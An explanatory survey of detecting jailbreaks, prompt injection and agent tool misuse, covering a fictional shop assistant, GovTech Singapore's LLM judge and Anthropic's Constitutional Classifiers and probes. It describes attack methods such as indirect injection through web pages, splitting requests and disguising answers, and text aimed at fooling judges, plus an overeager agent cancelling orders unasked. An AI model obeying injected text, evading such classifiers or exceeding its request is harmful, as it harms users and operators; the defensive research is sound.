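# Detecting jailbreaks and tool misuse in deployed language-model applications

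## Jailbreaks, prompt injection and where to check for them

A large language model takes in text and produces a likely continuation of it. Companies build applications on such models, such as chatbots, search assistants, coding tools and customer-service systems. The company that trained the model has taught it to refuse dangerous requests, and the company that runs the application adds its own instructions. Some people try to get round the training or the instructions, so operators place detectors at various points between the user, the model and the systems the model can reach. Detectors examine text or actions and flag those that look like an attack or misuse.

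### An online shop's assistant

An imaginary online shop has an assistant on its website that answers customers' questions. The assistant can read the customer's orders, browse web pages such as a courier's tracking page, issue refunds and send email. Before every conversation, the model receives the same text from the shop's developers, called the system prompt. It might tell the model to refund only lost or damaged goods and never to reveal one customer's data to another.

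The assistant is an agent, meaning an application in which a model chooses and carries out actions through tools, usually over many steps. The term has no settled definition, as the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* acknowledges, but the Forum, an industry body, uses much the same description. To issue a refund, the model writes a tool call, a request to run an outside function, with the details filled in (refund, this order, 40 euros). Ordinary software runs the function, so the model never has direct access to the shop's bank account. The software then returns some text, the tool output, which the model reads before deciding what to do next.

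A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to give output its safeguards should block. For example, a customer jailbreaks a shop's assistant by getting it to give instructions for making a weapon. Many jailbreaks work for a single request, while a universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a field.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of the user or developer. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the conversation, such as a customer's message that gets a shop's assistant to ignore the refund rule. In indirect injection, the text is in other content the model reads. For example, a dishonest seller could put instructions for AI assistants on a product page, which the shop's assistant would read while helping someone else.

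The software developer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. A day earlier, Riley Goodside had shown online that GPT-3, an OpenAI model, would abandon a translation task if the text to be translated contained an instruction to do something else, and that a warning in the original instructions did not prevent this. Willison chose the term by analogy with SQL injection, an old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

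In Goodside's examples, the hostile text was in the user's own input. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of indirect prompt injection, in which someone other than the user plants instructions in material that an application later fetches. The researchers steered Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4, with web page text that human visitors could not see. They also attacked code-completion tools and test applications they had built. They noted that email is another route, because an assistant that reads an inbox will read messages from strangers.

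Definitions of jailbreaking and prompt injection still vary. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*, an entry in a widely used list of security risks, counts jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Willison argued in March 2024 for keeping the terms separate, because jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside a model, whereas prompt injection attacks an application that combines trusted instructions with untrusted text. The two attacks share a mechanism. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a jailbreak as a user's instruction overriding the system's, and an injection as a tool's response overriding the user's. Willison's distinction is still more useful for screening traffic, because the attacker, the victim and the point of entry can all differ between the two attacks.

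### Three problems with different victims

When a user wants forbidden output, the attacker is the customer. The victims are usually people outside the conversation whom the customer might use the answer to harm. Willison thought the most common damage was milder, an embarrassing screenshot that hurts the company's reputation. A customer who talks the assistant into an undeserved refund is also an attacker, but the shop loses the money. The operator can't expect the user to complain in either case, because the user got what they wanted.

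When an agent is hijacked, the user is innocent. The attacker wrote the web page or email and may never have visited the shop. The victim is the customer, whose address and orders the assistant can read, or the shop, whose refunds it can issue. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* defines the attack by the involvement of this third party, who is neither the user nor the AI, and compares it to phishing. The harm depends on the tools. A hijacked translation app produces silly text, while a hijacked assistant with access to email can send private data to a stranger.

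The remaining problem has no attacker. Suppose a customer writes "please sort out my late orders", and the assistant cancels all four of them, including a birthday present due the next morning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes the permission checks in the company's coding agent, distinguishes two versions of this problem. An overeager agent understands the goal but goes further than the user would approve. An agent that makes an honest mistake misjudges what its action will affect, for instance by treating a shared resource as its own. Anthropic also lists a model that pursues a goal of its own, but wrote in March 2026 that it was not seeing this in practice.

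In the shop's accounts, a mistaken refund can look the same whether it was caused by a lying customer, a web page with malicious instructions, or an assistant that read too much into a vague request. The shop would respond to the first by closing the account, to the second by blocking the source, and to the third by narrowing what the assistant may do unasked. A detector that looks for hostile text would miss the third case because it contains none.

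### Why a model cannot firmly separate instructions from data

Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the user's text to the database separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. In a 2022 post, Willison hoped language models could similarly take instructions and data in separate slots. In April 2023 he added a note to the post saying this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture.

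A language model receives the system prompt, the customer's message, the order record and the courier's page as one sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), and computes which token is likely to come next. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with a database engine, which handles commands and stored values differently. Because a language model handles every token in the same way, there is no point inside it at which to stop a piece of data from acting as an instruction.

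Developers use labels to mark where the user's message ends and where a tool output begins, and they train the model to rank the system prompt above the user and the user above the tools. This ranking is a learned tendency that text in the input can weaken. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models infer who is speaking from the style of a text more than from its label. They measured this confusion inside the models during 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data. The success rate rose from 2% where confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

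Even with perfect labels, the same words can be data in one conversation and an instruction in another. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) illustrates this with an identical email placed in different contexts. In the shop, a customer might ask the assistant to summarise a seller's returns page, and the steps on that page are then just information. If the customer asks it to return the shoes the way the seller wants, the assistant has to follow those steps, so a detector can't tell from the page alone whether they are data or instructions.

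The same weakness can cause accidents without an attacker. In 2024 Willison described a chatbot that answered questions by searching the documentation of one of his programs. When asked about the meaning of life, it answered as a witty gerbil. Its search had retrieved a sample prompt from the documentation that told a model to play one, and the chatbot followed it.

David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection, and describes the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", a privileged component that a less privileged outsider can persuade to act for them. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as writing that the problem is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". If that is right, screening can make a successful attack rarer and less harmful but can't rule one out, so a shop that could not survive one should not give the assistant the access that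 would make it possible.

### Five places to check

This example follows a customer's request through the shop. The customer writes that a parcel has not arrived and asks for a refund if the courier has lost it.

The shop can catch jailbreaks and direct injections by checking the user input before the model receives it. This check will miss an indirect injection, because this customer's message contains no attack.

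The assistant then opens the courier's page, and the shop can check that tool output before it enters the model's context. Indirect injections come in at this point, so a check can catch them early, but they are hard to recognize. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), models have become less vulnerable to bare commands in web pages, and attackers have turned to messages that resemble ordinary business correspondence. One such email, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked half the time in testing. OpenAI says that filters on incoming text usually miss fully developed attacks of this sort, because detecting them amounts to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

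Next, the model proposes a tool call, such as a refund of 900 euros for a 40-euro parcel. Software can hold the call and check it without establishing why the model proposed it, so the same check is useful against a dishonest customer, a web page containing malicious instructions and an overeager agent. An O'Reilly opinion piece argues that checking the call is also easier than detecting a malicious instruction, because an attacker can disguise an instruction in endless ways, while software can simply compare an amount with a limit. OpenAI compares this to human customer service, where employers expect some callers to fool their staff and therefore cap the refunds staff can give. A cap would still allow a wrongful refund of 40 euros.

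The final reply is the last thing the shop can inspect before the customer reads it. This is a natural place to check for a jailbreak, because the reply contains the forbidden output however odd the prompt was. But a check at this point is too late to stop a refund that has already gone out.

Afterwards, reviewers can study the shop's stored logs without hurry and compare many conversations, which a check on a single message cannot do. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its tool use. Attackers usually have to refine an attack, so a run of failed tool calls can be an early sign of one.

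Commercial products check similar stages but group them differently. Microsoft's guardrails for models and agents support four intervention points: user input, tool call, tool response and output. Red Hat groups its checks into input, output and runtime, with runtime covering tool use.

### Four kinds of detector

At any of these places the shop can choose among several sorts of detector, which differ in cost and in what they can weigh.

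Fixed rules are ordinary code that compares a text or an action with a list or a limit, such as a ceiling on refunds. They take little compute and behave predictably when they check an amount or an address, but a list of forbidden phrases is a poor defence because an attacker can reword the message.

A trained classifier is a model that learns from examples of attacks and harmless items to score new items. Software compares each score with a threshold. The classifier can check large volumes of traffic quickly but may miss attacks unlike those in its training examples.

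A judge is a general-purpose language model that the operator asks whether a prompt, output or action is an attack. It can weigh context, and the operator can change the question without retraining it. But the judge also reads the hostile text, and an attacker can write that text to mislead it, as Willison noted in 2022.

A linear probe is a classifier that reads the internal activations of the model it protects, which are the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Because the model computes these anyway, the probe adds little more computation than a weighted sum, but building one requires access to the model's internals.

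### Counting the errors

A detector can fail by flagging something harmless or by missing an attack. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items it flags. The detection rate, or true-positive rate, is the share of attacks it flags. Missed attacks are called false negatives.

If a detector gives a score, the threshold is the score at which it starts to flag. Suppose the shop tests a classifier on 10,000 harmless tool outputs and 100 that contain an injection, at two thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1. The counts are invented for illustration.

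| | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks flagged | 90 | 60 |
| Attacks missed | 10 | 40 |
| Harmless items flagged | 500 | 50 |
| Harmless items passed | 9,500 | 9,950 |
| Detection rate | 90% | 60% |
| False-positive rate | 5% | 0.5% |

Raising the threshold cuts false alarms to a tenth but quadruples misses, and lowering it has the opposite effect. Only a better detector, or a further check on the cases the current one flags, can improve one figure without worsening the other.

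The rates also don't reflect how rare attacks are. At the lower threshold, the false-positive rate is only 5%, but 500 of the classifier's 590 flags are on harmless pages. Real traffic would probably contain a far smaller share of attacks than this test, and almost every flag would then be a false alarm. The right threshold therefore depends on what a flag does. If it only adds a warning to the model's context, the shop can tolerate many false alarms, but if it ends the conversation, 500 customers lose help for no reason.

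The attack success rate is the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal against the whole system, which neither of these rates measures. Of the 10 injections missed at the lower threshold, the model might ignore seven and the refund ceiling might stop another, leaving two successes in 100 attempts, or 2%. With the same proportions, the higher threshold gives 8%. The proportions may well differ, though, because an injection subtle enough to get past the classifier may also be more likely to work on the model.

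These figures cover only the attacks that were tested. An adaptive attack, which the attacker revises in response to the defence, can succeed much more often. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work in which human red-teamers, people with permission to break a system to find its weaknesses, routinely reached attack success rates of 100% against models with near-perfect scores on standard safety tests.

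## How Singapore's government chatbots use a language model as judge

GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, uses a language model to check the messages people send to the public service's chatbots. Le, Goh and Tang (2026) describe this judge in *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*. It looks for jailbreaks and direct injections in the user's input, taking the whole conversation into account. Web pages and other tool outputs would need a separate check.

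### Fast classifiers and slow judges

A check on live chat has to be quick because the user waits for it as well as for the answer. GovTech had earlier used PromptGuard, a Meta classifier with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), compared with billions in large language models. GovTech built PromptGuard into a screening service called Sentinel. According to GovInsider's *Five ways that GovTech Singapore is derisking AI development*, the platform that gives agencies access to commercial models has Sentinel's guardrails built in. GovTech warned in its *Overview of Guardrails* that such classifiers usually learn from known jailbreaks and may miss new ones.

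Le and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the design of small classifiers. A small classifier compresses a text of any length into one fixed-length list of numbers, so it can lose an intention that emerges only over several messages. Public collections of attacks are also a poor guide because they repeat old templates and pair them with harmless examples as simple as a greeting. A classifier can score well on them by spotting words such as "ignore", but real users also write such words in harmless messages. One told a chatbot to ignore most of the earlier prompts and then asked whether a taxi ride to work was claimable.

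A language-model judge handles indirect wording better, but it is slower because it is a much larger model and writes its answer one token at a time. Le and colleagues tried to keep this advantage with a tolerable delay by giving small general-purpose models very detailed instructions.

### From request to verdict

The judge is instructed to ignore fictional, academic, historical and code-based framings and assess the underlying request. For example, if a user mentions a novel they are writing and, two messages later, asks how the villain's phishing scam would work in detail, the judge should treat this as a request for a working explanation of phishing.

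The judge then sorts the request into one of five categories. Requests for general background are legitimate, and so are ordinary instructions, such as making a chart or leaving out links, even when forcefully worded. Attempts to switch off the chatbot's rules or extract its system prompt are attacks. So are requests for detailed harmful methods, unless their wording shows a protective purpose, which makes them safety knowledge. The novelist's request would therefore fail, but a question about recognising phishing emails would pass.

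The judge must write its answer in a fixed form. It starts with a draft category and a harm level, then reviews the draft for mistakes. If the draft flags the request, the judge checks whether it could be a normal instruction in blunt language. If the draft passes the request, the judge checks whether the user is effectively seeking harmful methods. Finally, it gives a verdict with low, medium or high confidence. Software converts the verdict and confidence level into one of six scores, from 0 for "confidently safe" to 1 for "confidently an attack", and by default flags anything above 0.5.

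Le and colleagues compared these instructions with those in OpenAI's Guardrails library, which request a verdict directly. They used the F1 score, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision (the share of flags that are real attacks) and R is the detection rate. Their own instructions scored higher on every model. Turning on the models' built-in reasoning as well added delay and lowered the score each time.

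The rules still depend heavily on wording. They would flag a citizen who is only curious about how phishing works, and an attacker can learn to word a request as if it were meant to protect people. The labels are also open to dispute. One attack that Le and colleagues print as representative asks for advice on organising a community against unwelcome government policies. They count a flag on that prompt as a success, but many people would call it a mistake, especially in a government service.

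### Accuracy, delay and cost

The test set contained 770 harmless prompts and 159 attacks. The team picked the harmless prompts by hand from real chatbot traffic, and many of them resemble attacks. The attacks came from PAIR, an automated red-teaming method in which one model keeps rewriting a prompt until it works on a target, in this case the public chatbots. Le and colleagues report precision and detection rates, and the counts below are calculated from those rates.

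| Detector | Type | Delay (seconds) | Attacks flagged, of 159 | Harmless prompts flagged, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | Small classifier | 0.04 | 25 (15.7%) | 37 (4.8%) |
| ProtectAI | Small classifier | 0.04 | 63 (39.6%) | 133 (17.3%) |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | Language model specialised in safety | 0.53 | 117 (73.6%) | 15 (1.9%) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | Judge | 1.52 | 138 (86.8%) | 30 (3.9%) |
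| Gemini 3 Flash preview | Judge | 2.02 | 146 (91.8%) | 37 (4.8%) |
| GPT-5 mini | Judge | 2.67 | 132 (83.0%) | 15 (1.9%) |
| GPT-5.1 | Judge | 4.04 | 125 (78.6%) | 3 (0.4%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Judge | 5.88 | 142 (89.3%) | 28 (3.6%) |

PromptGuard flagged more harmless prompts than attacks. The judges did far better. Their delays are not strictly comparable with those of the small classifiers, which ran on a local Apple chip while the judges ran on remote servers. GPT-5.1 had the best F1 score, 0.87, because it almost never raised a false alarm, but it missed 34 attacks while Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite missed 21. There were so few attacks that several of the gaps between judges amount to a handful of prompts. Le and colleagues also report beating Amazon's Bedrock Guardrails, but their figures imply that it flagged 767 of the 770 harmless prompts. A fault in the set-up seems likelier than a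 product that blocks nearly everything.

GovTech deployed Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as a central screening service for public chatbots. The published accuracy is for that model, but the service must since have moved to another one, because Google Cloud listed Flash-Lite for retirement on 1 June 2026, after which requests to it fail.

Attacks made up 17% of the test prompts. If they made up one in 1,000 live prompts and the judge performed as it did in the test, it would correctly flag about 87 attacks and raise about 3,900 false alarms in every 100,000 prompts. The real number of false alarms is probably lower, because the team chose many of its harmless test prompts for being tricky. Even so, a flag alone would be weak grounds for blocking someone's account.

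More thorough checking is slower and more expensive. *GuardrailAgent* (Chang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that compares each prompt with stored jailbreaks and then with summaries of published attack strategies. The judge caught 91% to 93% of jailbreak prompts in the paper's tests, but it took 6.8 seconds per prompt and cost about 0.6 US cents, or $6,000 for a million prompts.

*SelfGrader* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) instead shortens the judge's answer to a single number. A guard model grades a prompt from 0 to 100, and software reads the probability the model gives to each number at the first token of its reply. The model grades the prompt once for malice and once for harmlessness, and the software averages the two results. Without the harmlessness grade, the false-positive rate rose from 1.9% to 29%. The full method took 0.77 seconds and let through 2.5% of jailbreak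 prompts on average. It needs the model's token probabilities, which are easiest to get for an operator that runs the model itself.

### Adding more judges

Le and colleagues also tested whether several judges would do better than one. Each model scored the prompt separately, and software took a weighted average of the scores. The team chose the weights and the threshold using four-fifths of the data and tested them on the remaining fifth, repeating this until every fifth had served as the test set.

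The best single judge, GPT-5.1, had an F1 score of 0.880. Adding GPT-5 mini raised the score to 0.896, and adding Claude Haiku 4.5 as well raised it to 0.901. Most combinations did not help. Six of the ten pairs scored lower than the better of their two models, and every group of four scored lower than the best group of three within it. Adding a weaker model helped only when it made different errors from the other judges.

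A two-point gain is too small to justify the extra model calls and delay in live screening. Three judges require three calls per prompt, and even when the calls run in parallel, the user waits for the slowest. Le and colleagues suggest using the pair of GPT models to label data offline, where no user is waiting.

### Long or disguised text

The GovTech judge examines a prompt in one pass. An attacker can bury an instruction deep in a long document or encode it so that it looks like gibberish. Shavit (2026), of the security company Silverfort, proposes a procedure for such cases in *Recursive Language Models for Jailbreak Detection*.

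In this method a main model writes and runs a short program that controls the analysis. Software first checks whether the text looks like Base64, a common encoding, and decodes it if so. It then splits the text at paragraph breaks or, failing that, into pieces of about 1,200 characters. Each piece goes to a worker model, which returns a verdict, a confidence level and the signs of attack it found. The workers can run in parallel. If any worker flags its piece, the method flags the whole text, though a few fixed rules can overturn the result.

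Shavit ran 400 attacks and 200 harmless prompts through the method with three different models. DeepSeek-V3.2 detected 92.5% of attacks and flagged no harmless prompts, GPT-4o detected 97.0% and flagged one (0.5%), and GPT-5.2 detected 98.0% and flagged four (2.0%). GPT-5.2 caught only 59.6% of the same attacks when it read them in one pass, which suggests that the cutting and decoding were mainly responsible for the high detection rate. The comparison is shaky because Shavit reports both perfect precision and a 1.67% false-positive rate for the single pass, which is impossible. The method also took up to three times as long. Shavit suggests putting a lightweight filter in front of it and reserving the full analysis for risky inputs.

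When one worker's flag is enough to flag the whole text, false alarms become more likely as the text gets longer. If each worker wrongly flagged 0.5% of harmless pieces, independently of the others, a harmless document of 40 pieces would set off a false alarm 18% of the time (1 − 0.995^40). Another model wrote Shavit's harmless prompts, so results on them are weak evidence about long documents from real users.

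The method is also weaker against attacks split into pieces than its description suggests. Shavit describes linking clues from separate pieces to expose the attack, but the formal specification in the appendix doesn't include this step. Under that specification, an attack whose pieces each look harmless would pass unless one of the fixed rules caught it.

### Why one family of attacks is weak evidence

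All 400 of Shavit's attacks came from AutoDAN, a program that generates jailbreak prompts by mutating and selecting them. Chang and colleagues found that AutoDAN prompts look different but repeat the same instruction, to play an unrestricted version of the model. A detector that has learned to recognise that instruction will therefore score well on hundreds of prompts.

Prompt Guard's results vary so much between attack families that a single test can be misleading. In tests by Chang and colleagues, it caught every AutoDAN prompt, better than any of Shavit's results, but none of the encoded prompts and about a third of those from PAIR. It caught one in six of GovTech's attacks, which also came from PAIR. Results can vary even within a family, as when Zhang and colleagues ran AutoDAN against a different target model and 42% of the prompts got past Prompt Guard.

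PAIR is a harder test because its prompts vary more in meaning, and Chang and colleagues' own system caught only 70% to 77% of them. GovTech's figures are therefore better evidence than Shavit's, though they too rest on one way of generating attacks. Shavit did try a second set of attacks from a public catalogue and reports catching them all, but doesn't say how many there were. *Reflex-Guard* (2026), a study of small, fast classifiers, found that families of attack produce distinct detection patterns, and proposes adapting the threshold to them.

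### Text that misleads the judge

Researchers have since studied Willison's objection that hostile text can mislead the judge. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 works on judges and security, selected from 863 that were screened. It reports significant weaknesses and describes judges as both targets of attacks and tools for carrying them out.

In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested 15 attacks and 8 defences across 13 models. The attacks added text to bad answers so that a judge model would grade them higher. Several worked consistently across tasks and models, and models built for reasoning were no more reliable as judges. The defence that blocked the most attacks, breaking the text into unusual tokens, also made judges much worse at grading answers that had not been tampered with. Using a separate model call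 to detect tampering gave a better balance, but added one call per answer. If that call ran before GovTech's judge, the user would wait for both.

A chatbot user, like the writer of a bad answer, writes the text the judge reads. But the user's task is harder, because the same text has to fool the judge and still work on the chatbot. GovTech's fixed form has the judge criticise its draft, which gives it some chance to correct itself if it was misled. How much this helps is unknown, because the red-teaming model refined its attacks against the chatbots, not the judge.

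Other designers have tested their judges by attacking them. Zhang and colleagues used an attack that searches for text to add to the end of a prompt to make the guard more likely to allow it. None of these prompts passed their number-reading judge, while 47% passed Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, and 29% passed SelfDefend, another guard that relies on a model's written answer. Chang and colleagues added instructions aimed at the judge to their jailbreak prompts and found that these did not reliably manipulate it. They also reworded prompts to dodge the search for known jailbreaks. More prompts escaped that search, but the overall detection rate rose, so the comparison with published strategies must have caught them.

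Shavit's method has a weakness that is easier to exploit. When the software cannot parse a worker's reply, it records the piece as safe, so an attacker may only need to garble the reply. Flagging unreadable replies would fix this, but every harmless parsing failure would then raise a false alarm.

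## How Constitutional Classifiers screen a whole exchange

GovTech's judge examines only what a user asks. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also screens the chatbot's answers, but only on a narrow range of subjects. Its main concern is that a model might help someone without scientific training make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic detects such help with Constitutional Classifiers, which are language models it has fine-tuned (trained further on examples of one task) for this purpose.

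The classifiers exist mainly to stop universal jailbreaks. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) reason in *Constitutional Classifiers* that building a weapon takes many steps, and that a novice needs detailed and correct help with nearly all of them. A jailbreak that works on one question therefore does limited harm, but a universal one, which works on most questions, helps the novice as much as a model with no safeguards would.

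Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a calculation. Suppose a project has 50 steps, and a novice with an unguarded model has a 95% chance of completing each one. The chance of completing all of them is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Now suppose the safeguards let through full answers for 60% of the steps and half-detailed answers for the rest, and that a half-detailed answer gives a 50% chance of completing a step. The average chance per step falls to 77%, and the chance of finishing the project falls to about two in a million. They acknowledge that real projects are more forgiving because people can ask again when a step fails.

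### A written list becomes training data

The first version, from January 2025, starts with a constitution, a document that lists in ordinary English the kinds of content to block and to allow. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a post that accompanied the paper, gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. For chemical weapons, the constitution blocks help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals, and allows school chemistry, the safe storage of household products and dozens of other topics. Sharma and colleagues consider the allowed categories essential for keeping refusals down, since a classifier could otherwise learn to treat all chemistry as harmful.

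Anthropic's models then write most of the training examples. A version of Claude that was not trained to refuse writes requests in every category of the list, then harmful and harmless replies. Another model discards any refusals. Software creates more examples by translating the existing ones, paraphrasing them or recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also reads descriptions of known techniques and writes new attacks, a form of automated red-teaming. To limit false alarms, the researchers added harmless requests from outside contractors.

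Anthropic trained two classifiers on these examples. The prompt classifier reads the user's text before the model answers. It learns to block forbidden requests and attempts to agree on a code with the model. The reply classifier reads only the model's answer, as the model writes it. After every token, it estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold.

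Chatbots show answers word by word, so a classifier that waited for the full answer would delay all of it. If the classifier checks the answer as it is written, harmful details can get out before it reacts. In a test with 10,000 jailbreak attempts, 117 answers already contained harmful information when the classifier cut them off. During red-teaming, one apparent success came from a bug in the surrounding software that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier flagged the answer.

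Because the rules are in English, Anthropic can change them without collecting new data by hand. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a recent case. Claude Fable 5, a far more capable model than those of early 2025, launched with a biology classifier that deliberately blocked almost the whole field. Anthropic then spent several weeks rewriting the constitution to spell out harmless uses, generated new training data from it and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, the retrained classifier diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model.

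### Results and costs of the first version

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype and a later, more practical system, and the two sets of results should be considered separately. To test the prototype against human attackers, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bounty programme and offered up to $15,000 for a single technique that would get ten forbidden questions answered. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated 3,000 hours or more in total. A language model graded each answer by how much of the key information in an unguarded model's answer it contained. No technique in the 113 reports got all ten questions answered with at least half the detail of the unguarded model's answers.

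The prototype behind that result was impractical to deploy because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chatbot site. Many of the better reports also succeeded more by exploiting the grading than by getting past the classifiers. Some attackers reworded a question until it was nearly harmless, and others drew out extremely long answers, which gained points for their length.

The practical system used smaller classifiers and a longer list of allowed content, and it covered only chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues tested it with 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%.

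The 0.38-point increase in refusals comes from a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it amounts to about 19 extra refusals, and Anthropic notes that it was not statistically significant. The figure also depends on the topics covered. When the researchers applied the same improved method to the prototype's wider list of weapons topics, it wrongly refused about 1.74% of traffic.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week and invited people to try to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. About 339 people took part, in more than 300,000 chat interactions. The system held for five days, and then four participants got answers to all eight questions. Anthropic judged one of their techniques to be universal and another to be borderline. The conditions favoured the attackers because they could see at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was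 detailed enough, whereas a real wrongdoer would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although in normal service it could have patched them.

### Splitting the request and disguising the answer

Anthropic kept attacking its own design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe two kinds of technique that got past it.

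In a reconstruction attack, the attacker scatters pieces of a forbidden request through a longer, innocent-looking text, such as program code, and has the model put them together. The prompt classifier detects nothing forbidden in any one piece. In output obfuscation, the attacker gets the model to disguise its answer, for instance by replacing sensitive terms with harmless ones. The reply classifier checks only the answer, which may not show what the harmless terms stand for. An attacker can combine the two techniques to evade both classifiers.

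These techniques also make the model less capable, because it has to reconstruct and disguise text while it reasons. Cunningham and colleagues measured the loss on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level science, using two attacks on Claude Opus 4 that split the request and disguised the answer. The model's accuracy was 74.2% in normal use, 32.3% under the first attack and 49% under the second. Guessing among the test's four options would give 25%, so the first attack left the model only a little better than chance. The researchers were more worried by the gap between the attacks than reassured by the average loss, because the gap suggested that someone could find a technique that reduces accuracy less.

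Stronger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken. In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using five science benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1% of its normal accuracy on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% at its highest reasoning setting. On the same measure, Opus 4 had lost 56% and 34% under the two attacks of Cunningham and colleagues.

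Most of the 28 jailbreaks do not defeat current classifiers, and jailbreaks still degrade answers more on questions that need long reasoning than on questions of plain knowledge. Even so, Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to count on this degradation when they argue that a model is safe to release, which means safety depends more on the classifiers.

### Reading the answer next to the prompt

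Both kinds of attack work because each classifier reads only half of the conversation. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It scores the prompt first, then scores the prompt and the response so far after each batch of tokens the model writes. A scattered request often becomes recognisable once the model starts to reassemble it, and a disguised answer is easier to recognise alongside the prompt that set up the disguise. The classifier stores its computation on earlier text, so it does not have to reprocess the whole conversation for each batch.

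The change needed no special training, because the existing prompt classifier, a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 3.5, did well when the researchers gave it the replies too. But the old reply classifier was a smaller model, so having Haiku read every reply increased the compute needed for screening by about 50%.

To compare the designs, Anthropic again paid red-teamers, this time to get answers to eight questions about weapons. Cunningham and colleagues counted a technique as a high-risk vulnerability if it got more than five of the eight answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. They set both systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, so that neither could look stronger by refusing more.

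Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against a rebuilt version of the old pair of classifiers, and two in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier, which is less than half the rate. Four of the 13 techniques got all eight questions answered, and the red-teamers estimated that these took an average of 27 hours each to find. Only one technique got all eight answered against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours to find.

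### A cheap check before an expensive one

Running a Haiku-sized model on every exchange is wasteful when nearly all of them are harmless. The next design was a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Because the small classifier never refuses anything, its false alarms use only some extra computing time, so the operator can set its threshold low.

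In this cascade the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. Suppose the large classifier uses 3 units of compute per exchange and the small one uses 1. For 100 exchanges, the small classifier uses 100 units and the large one, which reads ten of them, uses 30. The total is 130 units instead of 300, and the small classifier accounts for 77% of it, as Cunningham and colleagues also report. The single exchange classifier used 5.4 times as much compute as the whole system. Much of that saving came from an updated large classifier with faster processing around it, rather than from the cascade. Those changes alone cut compute to a third.

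In a cascade, an attack that the small classifier misses never reaches the large one. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the small classifier's threshold so that it flagged the vast majority of attacks from their internal red-teaming. In the bounty programme, red-teamers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts, almost exactly the same rate as for the exchange classifier, so using less compute did not visibly weaken the defence.

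### A probe on the model's own activations

A small classifier still has to read the whole text itself, although the guarded model has already done so. A linear probe avoids the duplication by using that model's activations. After each token t, the probe computes

pₜ = σ(W · ψₜ + b)

Here ψₜ is a long list of the model's activations at token t, taken from all its layers, and W is an equally long list of weights learned in training. The dot product multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. Adding a constant b, also learned in training, gives the logit zₜ, a single number. A positive logit points towards "harmful" and a negative one towards "harmless". The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) turns the logit into a probability pₜ between 0 and 1, so a logit of 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and −2 becomes 12%.

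Cunningham and colleagues estimate that such a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters, small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

The plain formula has a practical flaw. The system stops an answer as soon as the score gets too high, so one odd token could end a harmless conversation. The researchers therefore averaged the logits over the latest 16 tokens during training:

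z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose the probe gives 15 tokens a logit of −4 and a single technical word a logit of 8. On its own, that word would score as almost certainly harmful, but the average is −3.25, so the conversation continues. If all 16 tokens have a logit of 2, the average is 2 and the exchange still scores as likely harmful. In live use, the system keeps a running average in which older tokens count for less, because this requires storing only one number.

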